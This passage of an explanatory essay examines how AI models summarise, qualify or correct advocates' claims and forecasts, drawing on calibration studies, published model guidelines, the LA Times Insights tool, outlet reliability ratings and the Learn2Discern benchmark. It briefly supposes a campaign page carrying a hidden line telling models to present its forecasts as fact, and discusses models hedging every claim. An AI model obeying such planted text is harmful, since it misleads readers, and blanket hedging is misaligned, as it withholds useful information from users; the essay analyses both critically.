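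Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether models choose suitable words. They gave nine models simulated forecasts of events such as floods and cancer, and had them pick one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4's phrases differed from the probabilities that experts attach to them by an average of only 0.08, while most of the other models, many of them small, were off by 0.24 to 0.41.

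The models also had to choose a phrase for how firm each forecast was. An even chance that rests on ten good studies is firmer than one that rests on a guess, though j is 0.5 in both cases. The models were weakest at this task. All nine, including GPT-5.4, did badly and mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the data showed. The 0.5 for data centres came from three invented probabilities, so a careful summary would have to convey that it is shaky.

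A model can also act as the grader. Belem and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 mini each original and its rewritten version without saying which was which, then repeated the comparison with the order swapped to cancel any preference for the first text. To check the grader, they had 129 people judge 240 of the pairs. The people agreed with each other only weakly, scoring about 0.25, while FactBank's annotators scored 0.81 on a similar scale. The grader's judgements had a correlation of 0.47 with the group's average, and a typical person's had 0.34. The grader is therefore a reasonable substitute for one human judge, but neither is reliable on a single sentence. Such graders are safer to use for comparing models over hundreds of summaries.

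This grader also measures only which text sounds more certain, and roughly by how much. To measure calibration, someone still has to supply j, either from experts' estimates or by waiting to see how often such forecasts come true.

### The cost of hedging too much

If overstatement were the only risk, a model could put "may" in front of everything. A standard way to score probabilities shows why this fails. Suppose a claim has a probability j of being true and the summary conveys m. If the outcome counts as 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, the expected squared error is

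(m − j)² + j(1 − j)

Only the first part depends on the summary's wording. In the earlier example, five of the ten forecasts are 95 per cent likely and five are 55 per cent likely. If a model writes "will" for all ten and readers take this to mean 100 per cent, the first part averages (0.05² + 0.45²) / 2, or about 0.10. If it writes "may" for all ten and readers take this to mean 50 per cent, the average is the same. Writing "probably" for all ten, read as 75 per cent, lowers the average to 0.04. Only wording that separates the two groups can lower it to zero.

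With these numbers, hedging everything is as bad as hedging nothing. In practice, one may do more harm than the other. Treating a possible tumour as definite could lead to needless surgery, while treating a definite one as only possible could delay treatment. It isn't obvious in general which is worse. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues argue that vague language could distort important decisions, but they didn't measure this, and they accept that some of the models' caution may be appropriate.

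Hedging every claim is especially unfair to advocates who are right. If a model writes that data centres "may have used" 485 terawatt-hours, a reader might think the claim is 60 per cent likely to be true when the evidence justifies about 95 per cent.

The statement "bills may rise by 40 per cent" can never turn out to be wrong. It is more useful to state that the advocacy group gave no date, method or source for its forecast, because the reader then knows what to ask the group for.

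## Whether a model should report, qualify or correct an advocate

The good summary of the constructed article included a statement that the IEA had not confirmed anything about 2030. The user had asked only for a summary, so one could fairly object that this statement went beyond the request.

A model could treat the article in three ways. It could report what the campaign group wrote and add nothing. It could qualify the article by attributing each claim and noting whether it is a measurement, a forecast or something no reader can check. Or it could correct the article by adding contrary evidence and stating what is probably true.

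### The case for only reporting

The argument for reporting rests on respect for the request.

1. Someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the article says.
2. A model should do what a person asks unless that would cause serious harm.
3. Anything the model adds takes space from the author and may colour how the reader sees the author's case.

Translators work this way, and few people would hire one who interrupted a speech to point out the speaker's mistakes.

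Some people who ask for a summary do want to know what the article itself says. A councillor drafting a reply to the campaign, for example, needs the group's claims as the group made them. Others want to learn about data centres and happen to have this article open. Both kinds of reader type "summarise this", and the model often can't tell which kind of summary they want.

The duty to do as asked doesn't clearly favour silence either. Most employers would be annoyed if a human assistant knew that the claim about the IEA was false and handed over a summary without mentioning it. Someone who favours reporting the claim uncorrected can answer that a wrong belief about terawatt-hours in 2030 isn't a serious harm, and that an employer who wanted a fact-check could have asked for one.

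Even a model that only reports has to attribute a forecast to the advocate who made it. If it leaves out "the group predicts", it states the campaigner's forecast in its own voice, which adds an endorsement the user didn't ask for. The worry about additions is fair when the model adds three paragraphs of caveats, but this attribution takes only three words.

### The case for qualifying

Here the argument starts from the reader's interest in believing what is true.

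1. Most people who read a chatbot's summary will not open the article, so only the summary can tell them how firm each claim is.
2. A model can usually see what kind of claim a sentence makes without taking a side on data centres.
3. A reader who knows the kind of claim can decide how far to discount it.

Some readers already know how firm the claims are. An energy analyst doesn't need to hear that a statement about 2030 is a forecast, and a model that explains this every time treats the analyst as a beginner.

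It is also easier for a model to identify what kind of claim a sentence makes than to decide which claims to comment on. Calling sentence 3 a forecast is hardly partisan. Noting that a claim has no source is riskier, because nearly every article contains unsourced claims, and a model that points them out mainly on one side of a debate is being partisan. Readers may also assume that the model has checked every claim it didn't flag.

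The premise about discounting is probably the weakest. A reader who knows that a claim is a forecast has reason to doubt it, but may not know how much. In the earlier example, a trusting reader of an attributed forecast was still 40 percentage points too confident in it.

### The case for correcting

1. The model sometimes has evidence that the reader lacks.
2. Passing it on costs a sentence or two and can remove a false belief.
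3. The model's estimate of what is probable will usually be better than the one the reader would have reached alone.

Sentence 2 fits the first premise well, because the IEA's own publications contradict it, but sentence 4 doesn't fit at all, because the model has no more information than the reader about what executives say in private.

The claim about better estimates is doubtful for forecasts. After reading some news, the small models Lu and Zhang tested greatly overestimated the chance that events would happen. The best current models may do far better, but a developer would need to show that before letting a model give people forecasts of their bills.

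When one model answers millions of people, a mistaken correction can mislead many of them at once. Suppose a million people ask about the same claim, each asks a different adviser, and the advisers err independently 10 per cent of the time. About 100,000 people get a wrong answer, with little random variation. Suppose instead that they all ask one model, which errs on 5 per cent of claims and gives everyone the same answer. The expected number of people misled falls to 50,000, but on any one claim the model misleads either nobody or all million of them. If it misleads everyone, nobody has a friend or colleague with a different answer that might prompt them to check. The effect is less extreme in practice, because chatbots vary their answers and people can choose between competing ones.

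Scale is an equally good objection to silence, though, because a model that repeats "the IEA has confirmed" to a million people spreads the campaign's error. Scale is instead a reason to give the evidence along with the verdict. If the model links to the IEA's report, any of those readers can catch a mistake in the correction, which they can't do if it only calls the article misleading.

### Corrections that lean one way

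A model can also mislead readers with accurate corrections if it corrects a larger share of one side's false claims. Suppose campaigners and the data centre industry each publish 100 false claims, and a model corrects 80 of the campaigners' and 40 of the industry's. A reader who judged by the corrections would think that campaigners were wrong twice as often as the industry. Quoting three favourable studies out of 20 misleads in the same way, though a model may correct unevenly without anyone intending it.

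A developer could check whether a model treats both sides alike by replacing the campaign group with a trade association that predicts, with no date or method, that data centres will cut household bills by 40 per cent. The model should treat that forecast exactly as it treats sentence 3. This is a better check than whether the model corrects both sides equally often, because one side may make more mistakes.

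The risk of bias is greatest when a model rates a whole organisation as unreliable, because such ratings may be biased, and smallest when it quotes a document that contradicts the claim. A sensible default is therefore to qualify the claim, and to correct it only when a source accessible to the reader clearly contradicts it. How far a model should depart from that default depends on the request.

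### Four requests about the same article

When a user says "Summarise this", the model should attribute the claims to the group, briefly note what sentence 3 lacks, and correct only the claim about the IEA. It shouldn't volunteer its own probability for the rise in bills. If the user replies that they only want the group's argument, the model can drop the notes but keep the attribution.

A user who asks "Is this true?" is asking for correction, so a model that only reports the article's claims has failed to answer. No single verdict covers the article, so the model has to assess each claim separately. The rumour about executives needs particular care, because failing to find support for a claim doesn't refute it. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) describes how Perplexity, an AI search service, treated a lack of support as refutation when a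 Georgian broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the site, he hadn't.

If a user asks "What will happen to my bill?", the model should ask where they live, look for the regulator's forecasts and the local tariff, and treat the campaign's 40 per cent as one weak piece of evidence. It may not need to mention the campaign, since the question isn't about the article. Just labelling the figure a forecast is little use to the user, who may have a decision to make. Suppose a household that pays £1,000 a year can pay £60 extra for a contract that protects it from the rise. A 40 per cent rise would cost £400, so on average the contract is worth buying if the chance of the rise is above 60 / 400, or 15 per cent. A rough range for that chance, with reasons, might help the household decide, but if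 the range runs from 5 to 30 per cent, the model should admit that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

A user who asks for help arguing a case wants advocacy, which people are entitled to write. The model should make the case as strongly as the evidence allows, without a rebuttal in every paragraph, and put its doubts in a note to the user. The note helps a campaigner because an opponent will find the error about the IEA in minutes, and "the IEA projects that demand could double" is nearly as persuasive as the false version. The model could suggest replacing the 40 per cent figure with a sourced local estimate and cutting the rumour unless someone agrees to be named as its source.

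If the user insists on "confirmed", the model should decline to write that sentence and help with the rest, because the sentence falsely attributes a statement to a real agency. One view is that the user is the author and will answer for it, but the leaflet's readers had no say in that. The model can include the 40 per cent forecast as the group's prediction, since it may turn out to be right.

### Opposing views that nobody requested

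On 3 March 2025, Los Angeles Times owner Patrick Soon-Shiong introduced Insights, a feature that automatically added other views to some of the paper's articles, whether or not readers wanted them. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the tool analysed pieces labelled "Voices", which included columns and editorials, estimated where their views fell on the political spectrum, and gave an annotated summary with different views from other sources. The Daily Beast reported that Perplexity supplied the technology, and Futurism noted that the paper's journalists had no input into the counter-arguments.

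One of the pieces was a column by Gustavo Arellano, who wanted Anaheim, California, to remember that it had removed four council members affiliated with the Ku Klux Klan a century earlier. Insights added a note that local historical accounts occasionally presented the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change, "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". The paper removed the note a day after the launch, according to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*.

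The managing editor, Hector Becerra, later insisted that the note hadn't defended the Klan, but thought its roundabout wording had led people to misread it. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* also reports Arellano's observation that news coverage had left out part of the note. The note's last four words, which he italicised, arguably make it a criticism of those local accounts. So journalists dropped a qualification, much as models do. But Insights had presented the sentence as a different view on a column against the Klan, so readers could reasonably take it as a rebuttal. The phrase "local historical accounts" also didn't identify any source they could look up.

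For a column on electricity bills, the other side might be the regulator's lower forecast, which a reader could use. But a tool that has to find another side to every column will sometimes find one that doesn't deserve the space, so the design probably made a bad note like this one likely. One bad note is little evidence of the average quality of the rest, which the coverage didn't measure.

Insights was still running on other opinion pieces in April 2025, though not on news stories. Soon-Shiong had also wanted a separate "bias meter", but the paper never launched it, to Becerra's evident relief. In *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, the journalist Joshua Benton (2025) objected to the political ratings too, which he thought would make opinion pieces less persuasive by making it harder for readers to change their minds. The ratings are also little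 help in judging accuracy, because each one applies to a whole article, whether or not every sentence in it is accurate.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, says models should be objective by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess that the user would like it.

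These rules settle the easier requests. "Help me argue this case" explicitly asks for a viewpoint, while "summarise this" does not, even when the user plainly sympathises with the campaign. A model that said in its own voice that bills "will" rise by 40 per cent would be hiding its uncertainty. It is less clear whether honesty about what it knows requires a model to volunteer a correction when the user wanted a summary.

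A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) encourages a model to raise relevant information and overlooked consequences, then leave the decision to the user. A one-line note about the IEA fits that well. The passage also warns that a model which privately decides what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". This might seem to argue against volunteering anything, but the warning is about people's wishes and choices.

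The Model Spec also ranks instructions by authority. The October 2025 version gives quoted text and tool outputs, such as web search results, no authority by default (OpenAI, 2025), and Mowshowitz found the ranking fundamentally unchanged a year later. If the campaign's page contained a hidden line telling models to present its forecasts as fact, the model should ignore it. The ranking applies only to instructions, so it doesn't settle how far a model should believe the page's claims.

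An August 2026 update is more directly relevant. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe it as clarifying how models should handle false or unsupported premises. "Why has the IEA confirmed 1,000 terawatt-hours?" has a false premise, and "Why will my bill rise by 40 per cent?" has an unsupported one. A good answer would reject the first premise and question the second.

All of this describes what OpenAI wants, and the company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully comply. In March, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests to measure how closely the models comply.

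### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Askell and Carlsmith explain in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, generally prefers cultivating good judgement to relying on specific rules, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. The constitution therefore has no set procedure for summarising a campaigner's article.

Claude's standards of honesty still apply. It should convey no more or less confidence than it has, and follow the evidence even where that conflicts with an official body. This matters for forecasts because official bodies can be badly wrong, as the IEA was about the growth of solar power. Claude should also volunteer information that it reasonably concludes the user would want, unless other considerations outweigh this. That supports correcting sentence 2 in a summary more strongly than a duty only to avoid false statements would.

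Askell and Carlsmith distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both speaker and listener understand are not the speaker's own view. A persuasive essay written on request is performative, so Claude can write "bills will rise" in a campaigner's speech without lying. But the leaflet's readers do not share that understanding. Whether Claude should write the false sentence about the IEA therefore depends on the harm it could do them, which the constitution leaves to judgement.

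Volunteering information is in some tension with the constitution's aim of treating users as "intelligent adults". Askell and Carlsmith reject help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt", a fair description of a summary with a caveat on every line, but they don't say how many caveats are too many.

### The broadcasters' toolkit

The EBU and the BBC published their toolkit alongside the study of AI assistants described earlier. In it, Yezza and colleagues want an answer to convey the warranted level of certainty, attribute opinions clearly, and disclose its sources' affiliations or partisanship. One of their examples is Gemini's answer about the chipmaker Nvidia, in which half the sources came from Nvidia itself. The evaluator from the German broadcaster DW thought the answer read a lot like a press release.

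By these standards, "household bills will rise by 40 per cent" is a bad sentence in an answer, because the certainty isn't warranted and the reader can't see that the claim comes from a campaign group. Yezza and colleagues also object to answers that omit important viewpoints or imply a false balance between them. Insights arguably implied a false balance while trying not to omit viewpoints.

The toolkit sorts statements into fact and opinion, but a forecast is neither. It defines accuracy as both agreement with known facts and faithful reporting of the cited source. A summary that repeats sentence 2 word for word meets the second requirement but not the first. The definition doesn't establish which should take priority, so it doesn't settle whether a model should report the claim or correct it.

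### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have dealt with biased sources for much longer than AI developers have. Under their guidelines, a partisan source can be acceptable, particularly for describing its own side's views, but its bias may call for naming it in the sentence itself (in-text attribution). Editors should also state uncontested facts plainly, since attributing one to a single person can make it look like an opinion. Sentence 1 therefore needs only a citation. The style guide advises caution with "claim", "reveal" and "admit", so sentence 4 would have to be reworded.

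Wikipedia also has a rule on predictions, headed "Wikipedia is not a crystal ball". It excludes unverifiable speculation but allows forecasts by reliable experts or recognised bodies in a field, provided they don't give one point of view too much weight. An editor could include the IEA's projection with its condition, but would probably leave out the campaign's 40 per cent figure unless good sources had discussed it, and would certainly leave out the rumour.

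An encyclopaedia can easily leave a claim out, but a model can't always do so when someone has given it the article and asked what it contains. Wikipedia also bars original research, so an editor may not publish a personal estimate of the rise in bills. A model asked "what will happen to my bill?" often has to give something very like one. Editors who disagree about a sentence can argue for weeks on a public talk page, whereas a chatbot chooses its wording in seconds and usually only one person sees the result.

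## How to test a model's judgement of sources

To grade a model's judgement of a source, a tester has to know how much trust the source deserved. In principle, the right answer is the source's likelihood ratio for the kind of claim it is making. The earlier ratios of 1.5 for an advocate and 7 for a disinterested forecaster were illustrations. To find real ones, someone would have to check hundreds of past claims from each source. Researchers usually use existing ratings of news outlets instead, though these ratings suit some purposes much better than others.

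### Ratings of whole outlets

NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* score more than 35,000 news sources from 0 to 100. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, NewsGuard uses nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. A site that scores below 60 counts as unreliable. Another rater, Media Bias/Fact Check, rates sites' factual reporting on a 10-point scale.

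*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then built a composite score for 11,520 web domains. No rater had covered them all, so the researchers estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones. They combined the ratings using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that captures as much of the variation as possible, in this case 68 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53, Breitbart 0.30 and the health site Natural News 0.00. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* extends the approach to 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries.

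Raters can agree about which sites are better and still disagree about how good a particular site is. Common Dreams, a progressive news and opinion site, got 0.03 from a panel of professional fact-checkers, 0.60 from the ratings firm Ad Fontes Media and 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check. Its composite score is 0.54, almost the same as Fox News's, but none of the three raters' scores is very close to that composite. The same raters' scores for USA Today ranged only from 0.73 to 0.92. Two sites are too few to establish a pattern, but raters may disagree most about outlets with a cause, since they have to decide how much a slant matters when the facts are right.

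A more basic problem, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge, is that one score per domain assumes everything on the domain is equally good. They think this is rarely or never the case. A campaigner's column in the New York Times gets the newspaper's score of 0.86. A single score for the Icelandic news site Vísir would also have missed the contributed opinion pieces that reviewers flagged.

A single reliability score misjudges an advocate with sound figures and poor forecasts. Suppose that 95 per cent of a campaign group's measurements are accurate but only 45 per cent of its forecasts come true, and that it publishes equal numbers of each. Its overall score would be 70 per cent, which is 25 points too low for its measurements and 25 points too high for its forecasts. A test based on that score would mark a model down both for correctly trusting the measurements and for correctly doubting the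 forecasts.

### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services have had a partial solution since the 1940s. The Admiralty code gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, sets out the version that the US Army and NATO used:

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Accuracy of the information |
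|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter reflects how often the source's earlier reports proved true, and the number reflects how likely this report is to be true given everything else known. If the campaign group were a C, sentence 1 would be C1, because the IEA publishes the same figure. The rumour about executives would be C6, because a 6 means nobody can tell whether the claim is true. Outlet ratings have no such grade for individual claims.

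The group still gets one letter for both its measurements and its forecasts. "Confirmed by other sources" is also a poor top grade if the other sources copied the first. Samet raises a similar difficulty, asking how an officer should grade a highly improbable item that a few sources all report.

Users of the code have trouble grading the source and the claim separately. Samet cites an earlier study of an army field exercise, in which matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3 made up about 87 per cent of all ratings, and B2 alone made up 74 per cent. Some matching is natural, because reliable sources tend to make true claims. But in a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course differed from their instructors' answer about 15 per cent of the time for the source and 49 per cent of the time for the claim, so the claim seems much harder to grade.

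Samet then gave 37 army captains exercises with the code. Only about a quarter treated the two grades as independent, and the captains attached very different probabilities to the same grade. Samet suggested replacing both grades with one number, the probability that the report is true, based on all the evidence, including the source's record.

A reader ultimately needs that number, and complete independence would be a mistake because a source's record is evidence about its next claim. But a tester who sees only the final number can't tell why it is wrong. A model might give sentence 3 a 70 per cent chance because it thinks campaigners forecast well, or because it thinks bills are likely to soar regardless of who says so.

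The wording of the test question also matters. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) had 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people judge information that came with grades for the source and the claim. The analysts rated an A5 report (a completely reliable source, an improbable claim) as more trustworthy than an E1 report (an unreliable source, a confirmed claim), but judged E1 more likely to be accurate. The non-experts also found A5 more trustworthy, but their accuracy ratings showed no clear difference. A tester who asks a model whether an article is "trustworthy" may therefore learn mostly how the model rates the publisher. It is safer to ask for the probability that a specific claim is true.

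### Ratings by language models

A model can also act as the rater. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, updated 2025), Yang and Menczer asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to score 7,523 news sites from 0 to 1, given only each site's address. They compared the results with the composite of Lin and colleagues using Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which measures how similarly two lists order the same items and runs from −1 to 1.

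The average correlation was 0.50 between a model and the experts, and 0.79 between two models. The models probably learned from much the same descriptions of these sites, so a tester should not treat agreement among models as confirmation that they are right.

Larger models more often declined to rate an obscure site, while smaller ones more often made errors. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Models are likely to confuse small campaign groups with similar initials more often than they confuse newspapers.

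To measure political slant, Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's, then compared the results for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. The experts rated left-leaning sites higher on average, so without this step a model that simply copied them would seem biased. The subtraction also hides any bias the experts share. By this measure, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites. When told they were Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning sites, and when told they were Democrats, eight favoured left-leaning ones. When the models answered as political independents, their slant mostly shrank and their ratings moved closer to the experts'. A chatbot that adapts to its user's politics might therefore also change its view of which campaigners are credible.

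*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) similarly compared models' ratings with those from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and also examined which words models associate with credibility. The models in both studies are now old. Even a model that rates a source correctly can ignore that rating when it answers a question.

### Whether the rating changes the answer

*Learn2Discern*, the benchmark that *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* introduced in July 2026, tests for that gap. Each trial has three steps.

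1. The model answers a question that has a numerical answer. This is its prior answer, P₁.
2. The tester says that a named news site gives the answer as C, and asks what the model thinks now.
3. The model gives a revised answer, P₂.

The questions cover trivia, numerical common sense, US opinion surveys, World Bank statistics and real web searches. The researchers know the true answer to each question and make each claim by multiplying that answer by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3. They attribute the claim to one of 132 news sites. Half the sites have high reliability scores and half have low ones, spread evenly over three levels of popularity. Because the researchers can pair any claim with any site, they can separate the effect of the source from that of the claim's accuracy.

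The size of the revision is

Δ = |P₁ − P₂|

If R is the site's reliability according to the composite of Lin and colleagues, then

source discernment = ρ(Δ, R)

This is positive when a model revises its answers more for reliable sites. The second measure depends on how much closer to the truth the claim is than the model's prior answer:

I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

truth discernment = ρ(Δ, I)

Suppose the prior answer is 50 and the truth is 60. If a site claims 120, the improvement is |50 − 60| − |120 − 60| = 10 − 60 = −50. The five possible claims give these values:

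| Claim | Error of the prior answer | Error of the claim | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 120 | 10 | 60 | −50 |
| 180 | 10 | 120 | −110 |

If the correct figure is 60 and a model first answers 50, a model that judges sources well would change its answer most when it is given 60 and least when it is given 180. If it is given 120 and averages that with its first answer, it answers 85, and its error grows from 10 to 25.

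The researchers ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models. Source discernment was close to zero for all of them, ranging from 0.019 to 0.06. Truth discernment ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. When a model began with a wrong answer, it moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it (22.1 against 21.3 per cent of all trials). Models were better at keeping a correct answer when they were given a false claim, keeping it between 53 and 92 per cent of the time.

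A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, but both correlations were tiny (0.07 and 0.03). Newer and larger models were generally better at truth discernment but not at source discernment. The researchers suggest that truth discernment depends partly on general reasoning, while source discernment needs specific knowledge about sites.

The near-zero correlations may partly reflect how the researchers calculated them. They define Δ in the units of the question, so a revision could be in the millions for a population but can't exceed 100 for a percentage. Pooling such different questions adds variation unrelated to the sources. The researchers also compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same claim, whether true or false, which avoids this problem. In these pairs, the model revised more for the more reliable site only 51 to 52 per cent of the time,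 where 50 is chance. Ties count as half, so a model that always accepts claims outright would score exactly 50.

Users seem to want what the benchmark measures. The researchers surveyed 299 American chatbot users, and 93 per cent agreed that a model should revise its answer more when the source is more reliable.

### Misjudging a source, or failing to use the judgement

A model can have low source discernment because it misjudges which sites are reliable, or because it judges them well but doesn't use that judgement when revising its answer. To tell these apart, the researchers had models rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before revising. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the experts' composite, so their judgement of sources was moderately good. The size of their revisions correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.089 with the composite.

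If a model rates sources poorly, a developer can give it better ratings, for example alongside each search result. But better ratings won't help much if the model doesn't use them. In the SMeL Test, models could often name the better source but still repeated the worse one.

The 0.46 figure probably overstates how far models normally use their judgement of sources. The prompt told them to update "significantly" for highly reliable sources and "minimally" for less reliable ones, and they rated the source and gave their new answer in the same reply. The figure therefore partly measures how well they follow an explicit instruction that they don't get in ordinary use.

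Prompts helped somewhat. Asking for a reliability rating improved source discernment, and asking models to check their original answer helped them keep correct answers. Step-by-step reasoning improved both measures of truth discernment. Describing the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment but made models revise too much, so they abandoned more correct answers. A developer who measured only source discernment would have missed this harm.

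The benchmark has several limits. It presents each claim in one sentence instead of on a page, and a model might reasonably doubt that a source such as Reuters made the claim. The researchers checked this with two small models by presenting the claim as a verified search result or a retrieved snippet, and source discernment did not change significantly. The benchmark also uses only numerical questions and one reliability score per site. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

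High source discernment is not always desirable. If a model knows that the answer is 60, it shouldn't move towards 120 because a newspaper says so, however reliable the newspaper is. A model that knew every answer would rightly never revise, so its source discernment would be undefined or close to zero. Advocates' forecasts are better for measuring source discernment because no model can already know the outcome.

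*Learn2Discern* contains no forecasts, but its formula for source discernment doesn't include T, the truth of the claim. A tester can therefore measure today whether a model changes its estimate of 2030 bills more when a forecast comes from a regulator than when it comes from a campaigner. Truth discernment can't be measured until the 2030 bills are known.

### Scoring forecasts after the outcome

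Once the date passes, testers can score a forecast with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

B = (p − o)²

The Brier score for a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The expected squared error used earlier to show the harm in hedging everything is the forecaster's expected Brier score.

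Suppose a campaign group states ten forecasts as fact and six come true. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A reader who takes the group literally gives each event a probability of 1, scoring 0 on the six successes and 1 on the four failures, for an average of 0.40. A reader who gives each event a 60 per cent chance averages 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24. A reader who knows nothing and answers 50 per cent every time averages 0.25, which is better than taking the group literally, even though most of its forecasts came true.

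The same score can show whether a model uses a source well. The tester asks for the model's probability before and after it reads the group's page, then scores both once the outcome is known. If the model raises its probability that bills will rise from 20 to 27 per cent and they don't, its score worsens slightly, from 0.04 to 0.07. If it goes up to 60 per cent, its score worsens to 0.36. Over many forecasts, a model that gives the group the right weight should improve its average score, although some individual scores will worsen.

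Vague wording makes forecasts hard to score. If "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent, and the event happens, the forecast scores anywhere from 0.64 to 0.04. The tester has to choose a number before the outcome is known, or ask the forecaster for one. A tester who fills in the details missing from sentence 3 is also partly scoring their own forecast. Projections are hard to score because they depend on assumptions. If governments change their policies, consumption of 700 terawatt-hours in 2030 wouldn't show that the IEA's calculation was wrong. Testers can score the calculation only where the assumptions roughly held, though they can still score a writer who dropped the assumptions and wrote "will".

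Telling good sources from bad ones also takes a lot of forecasts. A group that gets six out of ten forecasts right could plausibly have a long-run success rate anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent. To distinguish reliably between a source that is right 60 per cent of the time and one that is right 80 per cent, a tester needs about 80 resolved forecasts from each. Few campaign groups have published that many dated forecasts. Even 80 may be too few if they depend on the same events, since one jump in gas prices could settle 30 forecasts about electricity bills at once.

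Testers can pool similar groups, but this treats careful and careless ones alike. Old forecasts, such as those from 2010 about solar power in 2020, also work well for scoring the sources. But a model probably learned those outcomes in training, so testers need to test it on forecasts that resolved after its training text ended.

### Letting sources check one another

It would be much quicker if software could work out which sources to trust from the claims themselves. Xin Luna Dong and colleagues at Google proposed this in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). Their system extracts simple facts from web pages, such as a person's nationality, and estimates both how accurate each source is and how likely each claim is to be true. It starts with a guess about the sources' accuracy, uses that to judge the claims, uses the results to revise the accuracy estimates, and repeats until the estimates settle.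 It also allows for errors in extracting the facts. The researchers applied it to 2.8 billion extracted facts and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages.

A simplified version shows how the calculation works. Suppose a source with accuracy A gives the true value with probability A, and otherwise picks one of n wrong values at random. Each time a source states a value, the weight of that value is multiplied by

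n × A / (1 − A)

If there are ten possible wrong values, a regulator with an accuracy of 0.9 multiplies the weight of its figure by 10 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 90. A campaign page with an accuracy of 0.6 multiplies the weight of its figure by 15. But two campaign pages with the same figure multiply its weight by 15 × 15 = 225, so the campaign's figure is 2.5 times as likely as the regulator's. In the next round, the system lowers its estimate of the regulator's accuracy because the regulator disagreed.

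Agreement between sources is good evidence for nationalities and birthplaces, because many pages have independent access to the truth and their mistakes tend to differ. But nobody can yet observe household bills in 2030, so the pages contain only forecasts, and a system that scores sources by agreement will favour the most common forecast whether or not it is any good. Until the outcome is known, a source's trust score for forecasts measures how closely it agrees with the majority. In 2010 such a system might well have marked Greenpeace down for its high solar forecast, and it could not have corrected the score until the statistics for 2020 were available.

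One could instead score a source on the facts that software can already check and apply that score to the source's forecasts. But a source that gets those facts right may still forecast poorly, as the IEA did with solar power.

### Testing chatbots as people use them

Other testers score the whole answer and don't try to isolate how a model weighs one source. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, spent ten weeks in 2026 asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff compared the answers with their own and scored them on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance.

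No chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions, but some presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Overgeneralizing a rule in this way is much like stating a projection without its condition, because the claim holds only in some cases and the reader can't tell which. The study's practice of asking its questions every day is also worth copying, because a chatbot may attribute a forecast properly one day and not the next.

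Full Fact's definition of transparency includes conveying uncertainty, citing good sources and distinguishing fact from opinion. All three are relevant to advocacy, but a chatbot can do one well and another badly, so a developer would need a separate score for each to know what to fix.

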